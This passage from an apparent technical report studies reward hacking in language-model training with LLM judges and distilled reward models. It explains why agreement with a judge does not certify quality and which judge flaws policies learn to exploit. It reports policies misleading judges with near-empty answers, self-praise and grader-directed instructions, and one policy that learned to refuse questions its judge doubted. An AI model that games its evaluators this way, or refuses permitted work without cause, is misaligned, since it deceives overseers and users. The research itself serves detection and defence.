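A small gap right after retraining is weak evidence that the new reward model will last. Ye and Benton's score-only grader would have passed that check after each retraining and then failed within 200 steps.

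### Labelling continuously

Developers can send some outputs to the judge throughout training instead of waiting for the gap to widen. In *D2PO*, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) combined a few expensive labels with many cheap ones. The policy wrote pairs of answers, a reward model picked the better of each pair, and the policy learned from those choices through direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one, so it needs no numerical reward. At intervals, a gold source labelled a few recent pairs, and the reward model trained on these labels.

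In the four synthetic tasks, Singhal and colleagues used 1,600 gold labels at the start and 1,000 to 4,000 more during training. The reward model labelled another 16,000 to 64,000 pairs. In several tasks, the policy reached a higher gold reward sooner than online DPO with the same number of gold labels but no reward model. New gold labels were crucial for keeping the reward model accurate on the policy's latest answers.

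In most tasks, Singhal and colleagues sent the gold source the pairs that the reward model found hardest to separate. These labels would make a poor audit, because a reward model that greatly overrates a hack will score the hacked answer well above the other one, and the pair will not be selected. A developer who labels this way needs a separate random sample to estimate the gap. In these experiments, random selection generally worked about as well for training, so one random sample could be used both to train the reward model and to estimate the gap.

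Game agents produce too many observations for a judge to label them all. Motif's judge labelled messages only before training began. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) labelled messages from NetHack while the agent was training. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on a separate machine marked messages as helpful or unhelpful, starting with the newest. A small network learned to predict these labels and supplied the reward. The agent did not wait for the judge, so the system kept 80–95% of its normal speed.

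During 2 billion game steps, the judge labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the total. The agent matched Motif on every task except finding the Oracle, without the billion extra steps that Motif needed to collect its messages. When Zheng and colleagues kept only 1% of the labels, the agent with the small network performed about as well. A version that looked up labels in a table did much worse because it could not score unlabelled messages.

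Many NetHack messages recur, which helps explain why so few labels were enough. A chat model rarely writes the same reply twice, so the 0.04% figure probably won't hold there. The judge also mostly labels messages it has not seen before, while the agent may earn most of its reward from a few common ones. To estimate the gap in the reward the agent receives, the developer would therefore have to weight each message by how often it appears.

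A related NetHack experiment shows that using labels only from older behaviour can fail. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) asked the judge to compare sequences of play and favour those with less repetition, instead of dividing the reward by the message count as Motif does. The agent performed about as well as with the count when the labels were collected during training, but its performance collapsed when they were collected beforehand, probably because the policy changed so often during training.

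### Letting the judge score every output

Using the judge itself as the reward removes both the distillation error and the staleness. Lee and colleagues called this direct RLAIF. For each output, they had the judge rate quality from 1 to 10 and used the probability it assigned to each rating:

score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the judge assigns 50% probability to 7 and 50% to 8, the score is 7.5. Lee and colleagues then rescaled the score to between −1 and 1 and used it as the reward.

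Lee and colleagues compared using the judge's ratings directly as the reward with using an ordinary distilled reward model. Both methods used PaLM 2 XS, the smallest judge. Human raters preferred the directly trained policy's summaries 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues attribute this to avoiding distillation and a stale reward model, but the direct method's use of ratings may also have contributed, since the distilled model learned from comparisons between summaries.

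Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, used comparisons instead. At each step, the policy wrote two answers to a prompt, PaLM 2 L chose between them in both orders, and DPO updated the policy. In automatic evaluation, DPO on a fixed set of older preferences began to deteriorate sharply at about step 3,500, while the online version kept improving. In a four-way comparison of summaries, human raters chose the online version 58% of the time and no other method more than 7%, with the rest being ties.

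Guo and colleagues also ran online DPO with a fixed reward model choosing between the answers. The resulting policy won fewer than 30% of comparisons against the policy that learned directly from the judge. Both methods used DPO on fresh outputs, which suggests that the source of the preferences caused the difference.

Judge calls are the main cost. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 pairs, to see a change in behaviour. Asking the judge about each pair in both orders takes 512,000 calls, which cost about $800 at the Gemini 3.1 Pro price. Sampled checks over a 1,000-step run cost about $19.

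He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, trained on the judge's numerical scores without conventional reinforcement learning. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and the judge scores them. The policy then trains on its own answers as if they were examples to copy, with each answer weighted by

(p₀ / pₜ)^(α/(α+β)) × e^(A/(α+β))

Here p₀ and pₜ are the answer's probabilities under the starting and current policies, and A is its standardised score relative to the other answers. α and β control how strongly the method keeps the policy near its starting and current versions, respectively. Suppose both are 0.5 and an answer has become twice as likely as at the start. Its weight is 1.92 if A is 1 and 0.26 if A is −1, so the policy learns mostly from higher-scoring answers.

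He and colleagues found that numerical scores generally agreed with human preferences more often than direct comparisons did. On harmlessness, GPT-4's scores agreed 79.1% of the time and its comparisons 55.6%, but on helpfulness the two were almost equal. With GPT-4-Turbo as the evaluator, summaries from Direct Advantage Regression beat the reference summaries 98.3% of the time, compared with 78.5% for online DPO. Both win rates come from each method's best checkpoint, and a rate as close to 100% as 98.3% leaves little room to detect further change.

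Training for too long can do harm even when a strong judge provides the reward. When Ye and Benton trained directly on the expert's scores, the outputs eventually lost their variety. They stopped the runs early, based on how far the outputs had collapsed, and used the expert's score at that point as the achievable gain.

When the judge is the reward, D and J are the same measurement, so the distillation gap is always zero. Re-querying the judge can no longer reveal an exploit of the reward, because the policy was trained on the judge's scores.

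### The limits of a separate audit set

Fresh labels reduce the distillation gap, and Lee and colleagues' human ratings suggest that they often improve quality too. But as the gap closes, more of the reward that the policy can gain without doing better work comes from the judge's own errors. The judge's approval therefore becomes less useful for detecting whether the policy has learned to exploit those errors as training follows the judge more closely.

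A developer might reserve some prompts and judge queries for auditing to protect the check. The audit would then have new outputs and new random variation in the judge's scores, but the judge would still have the same biases.

Suppose the judge adds 2 points to answers that praise themselves, and training raises the share of such answers from 5% to 60%. The average judge score will rise by 2 × 0.55 = 1.1 points even if quality stays the same. If self-praise is equally common on the reserved prompts, the audit score will also rise by 1.1 points. Increasing the audit from 300 to 30,000 outputs would reduce the standard error from 0.115 to about 0.012 but would not remove the false improvement.

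Reserved queries can still show that a retrained reward model has memorised its labels without learning to judge new outputs, or that the policy performs well only on its training prompts. They also keep judge scores that were too high by chance in training from counting again in the evaluation. They therefore give a fair measurement of agreement with the judge, but they can't show whether a higher score comes from better work or from better exploitation of the judge.

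Guo and colleagues trained with PaLM 2 L but used a different model, Gemini Pro, for their main automatic evaluation, to reduce the risk of overfitting and reward hacking. They reached the same conclusion when they repeated the comparison of online and older preferences with PaLM 2 L as the evaluator, and human raters also favoured the online version. The human ratings were needed to show that the training judge had picked the better method.

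## Why agreement with the judge does not certify intended behaviour

When the distilled reward model and the judge agree, both can still be wrong, because re-querying compares one proxy with another. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The designers want outputs with a high intended value, V.
2. The policy trains on the distilled score, D, which stands in for the judge's score, J.
3. The judge's score stands in for V, and has errors of its own.
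4. Re-querying gives the developer J. No step of the check measures V.

With all three quantities on a common scale, the reward's total error on any output splits into two parts:

D − V = (D − J) + (J − V)

Here D − J is the distillation gap and J − V is the judge gap. Re-querying measures only the distillation gap.

Suppose the distilled model scores an answer 8.5 out of 10, the judge scores it 8.3, and its intended value is 3. The distillation gap is 0.2, the judge gap is 5.3, and the total error is 5.5. The developer sees only the 8.5 and the 8.3, and would see the same two scores if the answer's intended value were 8.3.

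The premise most open to dispute is that the judge has errors large enough to matter. If it had none, J − V would be zero and agreement would settle the question. Gao and colleagues made this true by stipulation. For a real judge, Wang and colleagues write the score as

J = V + B + noise

where B is the combined effect of the judge's biases on that output. Noise averages out over many outputs, but B does not. In their definition, reward hacking occurs when the average of B rises during training while the average of V stays level or falls. The judge's score can rise throughout.

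The same structure appears when one language model learns to imitate another. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (2025) describes an experiment with an oracle model that represents the truth, a teacher trained on the oracle's outputs, and a student trained on the teacher's. The paper reports that a student trained on a fixed dataset could get closer to the teacher without getting closer to the oracle, and that generating new data during training largely prevented this. The researchers could measure the problem because they had built an oracle for comparison, which a developer using a judge usually lacks.

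### Four combinations of verdict and quality

For outputs that the distilled model rates highly, there are four possibilities:

| | Output is good | Output is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge's score is high** | Improvement | Hack missed |
| **Judge's score is low** | False alarm | Hack caught |

Re-querying shows whether the reward model and the original judge agree on an output, but not whether the output reflects intended behaviour. The gap between their scores is small for both genuine improvements and missed hacks, and large for both caught hacks and false alarms.

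A false alarm occurs when the judge wrongly rejects a good output that the distilled model scored correctly. Retraining the distilled model on the judge's label would then teach it the judge's mistake. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examined which errors a policy picks up when a language-model judge supplies the reward. When the judge's wrong rejections followed a pattern, the policy generalised them. A mild tendency in the judge became a fixed rule in the policy, which refused to answer questions the judge was doubtful about. Using several judges as a jury did not remove the doubts they shared.

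Agreement can also hide the loss of good outputs that the judge wrongly rejects. Once the distilled model has copied this error, both models give those outputs low scores, and the policy learns to avoid them. They then disappear from the sample the developer sends to the judge.

### A hack that re-querying caught and one it missed

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied whether reward models that reason before scoring train better policies than those that score immediately. In their experiments, the same judge caught one hack and missed another.

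The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before answering. It scored answers to a wide range of instructions on a scale from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of these scored answers to train distilled reward models from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

The non-reasoning copies learned to output a score directly. The reasoning copies, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the judge's written reasoning along with its score. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

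1 − (predicted score − judge's score)² / 81

or −1 if the copy produced no valid score. A prediction of 6 when the judge gave 9 would earn 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89. This stage mainly fixed formatting. Before it, 5–10% of the copies' outputs were malformed, and afterwards fewer than 1% were.

Liu and colleagues trained three policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals during training, both the copy and gpt-oss-120b scored the policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts, which amounts to the re-querying procedure.

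The check worked with the non-reasoning copies. Most policies eventually earned the maximum reward of 9 while gpt-oss-120b's score for them dropped, so a developer comparing the two curves would have known to stop. The drop happened with every size of copy, though larger copies generally delayed it and allowed a higher peak. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths with the largest copy, but it did not prevent the drop.

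With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning copies, the policies again earned close to the maximum reward, but this time the score gpt-oss-120b gave them rose as well. It climbed slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. Judged by the distillation gap, these were the successful runs.

Liu and colleagues then read the outputs. The answers failed to do what users had asked and instead misled the judge into giving them high scores. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning copy used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. Liu and colleagues think the sudden acceleration marked when the policies discovered an effective strategy. A developer who sees both scores jump late in training therefore has reason to read the outputs before trusting the scores.

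The same policy also did well with a judge it had never trained against. The Arena-Hard benchmark uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model, so it differs from the training setup in its judge, its prompts and its use of comparisons instead of scores. On creative writing, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%), Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and the baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash (50%). On hard technical questions it scored only 39.1%. A Llama policy trained with a reasoning copy that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard questions, also by misleading the judge.

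The experiment did not measure the intended value of the outputs at each step, so it does not show how the judge gap grew. The policies based on the two Qwen models also did less well on Arena-Hard. But one clear case is enough to show that the distilled model and the judge can agree on outputs that fail the user.

### Why agreement on a test set did not predict the outcome

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each copy agreed with gpt-oss-120b on 738 fixed examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, on which 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. They also varied how they trained the copies. The table compares this agreement with how gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies later changed.

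| Distilled reward model | Agreement before training | Judge's score as training continued |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Fell |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, given the judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Rose |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Rose |
| Reasoning, 4B, never shown the judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, never shown the judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Fell |
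| Reasoning, 8B, medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed |
| Reasoning, 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Fell |

The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning copy agreed with the judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning copy did, but their outcomes were opposite. The copy with rubrics agreed with the judge more than any other in the table, but the policies trained with it still overoptimised.

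Learning from the judge's own reasoning, and from enough of it, made the difference. The short reasoning averaged 43 tokens, the medium 200 and the full version 982. Reasoning alone was not enough. When Liu and colleagues used the ordinary Qwen3-4B as a reasoning reward model, without training it to imitate gpt-oss-120b, the policies improved only slightly by gpt-oss-120b's standards.

A likely explanation is that a copy trained on the judge's reasoning still matches the judge on unusual outputs, including those the judge gets wrong. Liu and colleagues did not test this directly, but it fits their results with the smallest copies. Scores from gpt-oss-120b also fell for policies trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning copy, though less than for those trained with a non-reasoning copy of the same size.

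If this explanation is right, improving the distillation can make re-querying less likely to detect reward hacking. A poor copy has errors that the judge lacks, and the policy tends to exploit those first, which re-querying can detect. If the copy stays faithful as the policy's outputs change, the errors left to exploit are mainly the judge's own, and re-querying the same judge cannot reveal them.

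### Measuring the judge gap where answers can be checked

On tasks with a correct answer, researchers can measure the judge gap directly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did this with human judges in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguished the same three quantities: whether an answer was correct, whether an evaluator approved it, and the reward used in training. The policies, each with about 7 billion parameters, answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. Evaluators had 3 minutes for each question and 10 minutes for each program.

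Training made the policies more persuasive, raising human approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points depending on the task and the reward, but barely changed correctness. On questions answered wrongly both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model that imitated human ratings on that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on general chatbot preferences. These evaluators gave fresh judgments on new outputs, as a re-queried judge would, and their approval rose along with the reward. Evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

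Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used no distilled reward model, so there was no distillation gap. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics questions, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

If a is the share of correct answers, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

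judge gap = pass rate − a = (1 − a) × f − a × m

Before training, a was 0.21, f was 0.65 and m was 0.04, which gives a gap of 0.51. In one of the trained models, f had risen to 0.91 while a and m were almost unchanged, so the gap was about 0.72. The average gap over three runs was 0.74.

Since f cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a, so a policy that gets most answers right leaves little room for this kind of error. To keep the policy's accuracy low, Zhou had stopped it from reasoning step by step. When the policy could reason, it started at 84% accuracy on a related set of questions, and the gap after training was only 0.09. The very large gap therefore applies to policies working near the limit of their ability.

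### If the judge is much stronger than the policy

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, neither a 120-billion-parameter judge nor GPT-4.1 was safe from an 8-billion-parameter policy.

Zhou tested the effect of judge size by having larger Qwen3 models judge the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers. None of these models had been used in the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
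|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |

Larger judges did better, but training against the smallest one made the wrong answers more convincing to all of them.

A judge can also accept wrong answers to questions it is able to solve. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these questions on its own but accepted 91% of the trained policy's wrong answers. The policy produces so many outputs during training that it can find a weakness in the judge without any model of how the judge works.

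Simple selection has a similar effect. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and used the judge to select one. The judge's pass rate exceeded the real pass rate by 20 percentage points when there was only one program to choose from, and by 59 points when there were 16. The share of selected programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter judge with an 8-billion-parameter one reduced the 59-point gap to 38 points.

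A good result on a separate benchmark does not rule out reward hacking either, if another language model grades it. One of Wang and colleagues' policies, trained with a planted bias towards self-praise, scored 23.7 on an instruction-following benchmark, against 33.3 for a policy trained without the bias. But on Arena-Hard it scored 10.5 against 8.5, so the hacked policy appeared better. They suggest that some hacked outputs matched the preferences of Arena-Hard's judge.

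### If the judge's errors are constant

Yang and colleagues defend the judge more carefully by arguing that a fixed bias cannot change the trend. Schultzberg (2026) worked out when a similar argument holds for pass/fail verdicts in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*

Suppose a share p of outputs is good. The judge accepts a share s of the good outputs and rejects a share q of the bad ones. Then

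pass rate = s × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

If s and q stay the same, any change in p changes the pass rate by (s + q − 1) times as much. With s at 0.90 and q at 0.95, the multiplier is 0.85, so a real improvement of 2 percentage points raises the pass rate by only 1.7 points.

The measured change can go in the opposite direction from the real one if the judge treats new outputs differently from old ones. In Schultzberg's example, quality improves by 2 points to p = 0.65, but the judge accepts only 87% of the good new outputs instead of 90%. This lowers the measured acceptance rate by 0.03 × 65 = 1.95 points, and the 2-point improvement appears as a decline of 0.25 points.

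Reward hacking usually produces the opposite mistake. Suppose p falls from 0.65 to 0.60 while the judge becomes worse at rejecting bad outputs, with q falling from 0.95 to 0.75:

before: 0.90 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35 = 60.25%

after: 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 64%

The judge reports a gain of almost 4 points while quality has dropped by 5.

A judge's error rates depend partly on the outputs it scores, so they can change even if the judge does not. Zhou froze the untrained model as the judge and had it score wrong answers from before and after training, using the same prompt. The share it accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter one, because training had favoured wrong answers that the judge would accept.

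This also limits statistical corrections. A developer can have people label some outputs, use the labels to estimate the judge's error rates, and adjust later scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that such corrections can fail when the later outputs differ from the labelled ones. Some methods assume that a given verdict implies a fixed chance that the output is correct, which stops being true when the share of correct outputs changes. The more robust alternative assumes that the judge's error rates on correct and incorrect outputs each stay the same. That assumption is reasonable for many evaluations, but Zhou's results show that training against the judge can make it false.

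Errors cancel reliably only in the distillation gap, because subtracting J from D removes any error the distilled model copied from the judge.

### If the developer improves the judge's prompt

Liu and colleagues had already instructed gpt-oss-120b to check for answers crafted to win a high score, and to treat them as very poor. After finding the deceptive outputs, they rewrote the prompt to target that specific pattern and added further rules to the system prompt, which gpt-oss-120b should prioritise. They tried several times, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect the pattern.

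Zhou had more success, though not with every prompt. When told to recompute the answer and reject it if uncertain, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When required to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2%.

Answering first works because the judge can accept a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake. If it reaches its own answer independently and requires an exact match, then

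f ≤ 1 − the judge's accuracy at solving the problems

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the questions, so it should accept at most 7% of wrong answers. With the recompute prompt, it accepted 72% of them, which shows that seeing the proposed answer influenced its calculation.

Zhou also trained policies with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. This judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers across three runs. Changing how the judge works can therefore prevent this kind of hacking, at least in mathematics.

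Having the judge answer first works only if it can solve the problem. In the coding test, this reduced the 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 to 23 points but increased the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's gap from 59 to 64, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that can be compared exactly, which rules out stories and advice. Arena-Hard's prompt for hard questions already has the judge write its own answer first, and the policy trained with a pairwise reasoning copy still scored 86.2% on those questions.

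A new prompt may well reveal a hack that the old one missed, and trying several takes little effort. But even if the distilled model agrees with a judge given a better prompt, both are still proxies for the intended behaviour.

### How much evidence agreement provides

Agreement does count for something. It makes one explanation for a high reward, an error in distillation, much less likely. The judge's approval is also evidence of quality, and its strength depends on how much more often the judge accepts good outputs than bad ones:

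odds that an accepted output is good = odds before judging × (share of good outputs accepted / share of bad outputs accepted)

In Zhou's experiment, the untrained policy was right 21% of the time. The judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.5, so an accepted answer had a 28% chance of being correct. After training, the judge still accepted 96% of correct answers but also 91% of wrong ones. This lowered the ratio to about 1.07, so acceptance raised the chance that an answer was correct only from 20% to 21%.

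The distilled model's approval adds little evidence beyond the judge's, because it learned from the judge and tends to share its mistakes. Agreement between two separately developed models is better evidence. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each judged whether AI agents had exploited shortcuts that researchers had planted in machine-learning tasks, and they agreed on 93.6% of runs. People labelled a small set of mostly difficult cases, and the models' shared verdict matched the human label in 18 of the 23 cases where they agreed. The rate is probably higher on ordinary cases. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the unanimous verdict of three leading models, but still treated it as a stronger reference rather than ground truth.

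Some outputs can themselves cause two models to agree. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) studied a form of distillation in which a teacher model predicts each next word of the student's text. When the student started repeating itself, the teacher began predicting the repetition too. Sixteen repetitions reduced the measured difference between the two models by a factor of 63, without improving the student's reasoning. A judge that scores finished answers works differently, but in this study the two models matched more closely because the text got worse.

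Agreement should raise a developer's confidence most when separate evidence shows that the judge ranks the policy's current outputs correctly. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this by training a 4-billion-parameter policy against several flawed verifiers, while an exact verifier scored every output. The flawed verifiers that still ranked outputs in the right order, including a language-model judge, did no harm. Among the others, damage rose with the verifier's selection errors 2.3 times as steeply when it was too lenient as when it was too strict, measured across four verifiers. Agreement with a strict judge that ranks outputs well therefore justifies much more confidence than the same rate of agreement with a lenient judge.

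### Why agreement means less as training proceeds

Developers usually choose a judge because its scores track quality on ordinary outputs. A proxy can correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour and still be wrong by any amount on outputs that policy almost never produces. *Correlated Proxies* shows this in a traffic simulation. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys when people drive normally, but training a policy to maximise it broke that relationship, and journeys became longer than under the original policy.

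A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, limits how much the average judge gap can have changed:

change in average judge gap ≤ σ × √χ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of J − V among the starting policy's outputs. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (w − 1)² over those outputs, where w is an output's current probability divided by its starting probability. It measures how far the policy has moved. *Correlated Proxies* uses the same divergence to guarantee an improvement in the true reward, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on that framework.

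Suppose J and V each have a standard deviation of 1 on the starting outputs and a correlation of 0.8, so the gap between them has a standard deviation σ of about 0.63. If training raises one type of output from 1% to 2% and changes nothing else, χ² is about 0.01, and the average gap can have changed by at most 0.06. If that type rises to 60%, χ² is about 35 and the limit is 3.75, almost four times the original standard deviation of quality. The judge may still be accurate, but its accuracy on the starting outputs is no longer strong evidence of that.

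The same small distillation gap is therefore stronger evidence of intended behaviour at step 50 than at step 1,000, because the earlier outputs still resemble those on which people tested the judge. To regain some confidence later in training, the developer needs people or another independent measure to assess a sample of recent outputs.

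## How training finds a judge's errors

A few of the answers a policy writes have flaws that the judge misses. Rewarding those answers makes the flaws more common, so they earn more reward and spread further. Experiments that reward the policy directly with the judge's verdicts, without a distilled model, show this process most clearly.

### Near-empty answers that earned full reward

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed in this way. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response matched the reference. The reward was 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. The policy had learned to write short phrases that announce a solution without giving one,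 and the judge consistently accepted them.

This judge was fooled even though it had been given the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues then tried ten near-empty responses on other judges. On questions from many subjects, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 51.4% of the time on average, Llama 3 70B 66.2% and GPT-4o 10.4%. OpenAI's o1 averaged only 0.9%, but on a different benchmark it accepted one of the responses 10.8% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted only 9.0%, so a larger judge was not always safer. Having the judge reason first, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help.

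Retraining the judge largely fixed this flaw. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judges accepted almost none of the ten responses, although none of the ten had appeared in the training data. This method repairs a flaw that developers already know about, but they still don't learn from it which of the judge's other flaws a policy will find.

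Testing a judge's accuracy does not reveal which errors training will find. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check mathematical answers against a reference. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers it accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. They then used it to help reward a 7-billion-parameter policy. As a gold signal, they had GPT-4o score the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply above GPT-4o's score, which later fell steeply. The policy had started answering with single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text.

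Before fine-tuning, the same model was less accurate and accepted many meaningless answers in direct tests. Yet the policy trained with it never exploited this weakness.

### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain this puzzle by looking at the policy as well as the judge. Training can reinforce a flaw only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore define a flaw's exposure as the number of rewarded responses it can expect at each training step:

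exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts

Their policy wrote 8 answers to each of 32 prompts, or 256 responses per step. If a flaw appears in 1% of responses and the judge accepts it 75% of the time, its exposure is

256 × 0.01 × 0.75 = 1.92

rewarded responses per step. No flaw with a lower exposure than this took hold in their main experiment. By comparison, a flaw that the judge always accepts but that appears in one response in 10,000 earns a reward about once every 39 steps.

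To test the idea, Lyu and colleagues had to change how often a flaw appeared without changing the judge. They studied 14 kinds of flawed answer, including near-empty answers, gibberish, unsupported claims of correctness and instructions addressed to the grader. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced these flaws by itself only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so they seeded them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with flawed ones.

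They divided the 14 flaws into three groups and made three starting policies. In each policy, every flaw in one group made up 0.3% of the examples, every flaw in another group 1.2%, and every flaw in the remaining group 4.0%. Each group had a different rate in each policy, so every flaw appeared at all three rates regardless of how readily a judge accepted it.

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps, across seven judges. Lyu and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited when the share of answers that were wrong in that way and accepted by the judge had risen by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that flaw in 6 of the 12 runs, and the flaw's frequency alone in 2.

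Acceptance alone was better at predicting whether a flaw would be exploited at all than which flaw would be exploited first. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, it ranked exploited flaws above unexploited ones 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure. Exposure was mainly better at predicting which flaw would come first.

Six more runs tested this with only two seeded flaws, chosen so that one was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. In one run, unsupported claims of authority appeared in 2.13% of responses and the judge accepted 61% of them, for an exposure of 3.33. Unsupported explanations appeared in 0.59% and the judge accepted 90%, for an exposure of 1.35. In all six runs, the flaw with the higher exposure took hold first.

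It also gave a rough estimate of the onset. The main runs fitted the formula

onset step ≈ 281 / exposure^1.03

An exposure of 1.92 gives an onset near step 144, and doubling the exposure gives an onset near step 70. In the six two-flaw runs, onset came earlier, at 62–73% of the predicted step.

Lyu and colleagues also trained policies with the two judges from Huang and colleagues' puzzle. The fine-tuned judge accepted two kinds of near-empty answer on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs. It exploited the original model in one run, the only one where that judge's highest exposure passed 1.92.

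A newer judge can have the same weakness. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model released in 2026 accepted one kind of near-empty answer on 84.7% of problems but accepted almost no answers with the other flaws. In the run where these near-empty answers made up only 0.3% of the seeding examples, Lyu and colleagues correctly predicted that the policy would not exploit the weakness.

### After the first flaw

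Blocking a flaw the policy has found may delay reward hacking only briefly. In two further runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the flaw the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy exploited a different flaw instead, only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

Exposure at the start of training also poorly predicts what happens after the first exploit. In six runs, a second flaw took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. In three of these runs, the second flaw had replaced the first by step 300, although its exposure at the start was only 0.89 to 1.46. Once most answers in a group share one flaw, an answer can gain an advantage only if the judge accepts it more often than answers with that flaw.

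The evidence covers one small policy, math problems with whole-number answers, and flaws that the researchers planted. A larger policy might find a flaw that nobody anticipated.

### Why only hard prompts were affected

Lyu and colleagues sorted problems by how often the untrained policy solved them in eight attempts: once or twice for hard problems, five to seven times for easy ones. They trained on each set separately, using 12 combinations of judge and starting policy. The policy exploited a flaw in the judge in 7 of the 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy problems. Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7% of flawed answers on both sets, so they were no more lenient on the hard problems.

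The difference probably comes from how GRPO turns rewards into updates. Besides comparing each answer's reward with the group's average, it divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems, which gives an accepted answer an advantage of 1.87, compared with 0.69 on easy problems, where they accepted about 65%. When a judge accepts a flawed answer to a hard problem, that answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so training reinforces it strongly.

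Rejections also matter, because they push the policy away from the flaw. If the judge accepts a flaw with probability a, the average advantage of answers with that flaw is proportional to

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For a flaw that the judge accepts 60% of the time, this is 1.0 on the hard problems and −0.1 on the easy ones. The flaw therefore gives the policy an advantage when good answers are rare and a slight disadvantage when they are common. This also explains the one wrong prediction among the four runs in which Lyu and colleagues blocked a flaw. The judge accepted the predicted flaw 30% of the time and the policy's average answer 26% of the time, so the flaw had almost no advantage.

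The hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, which may have contributed to the result.

### Fluent wrong answers

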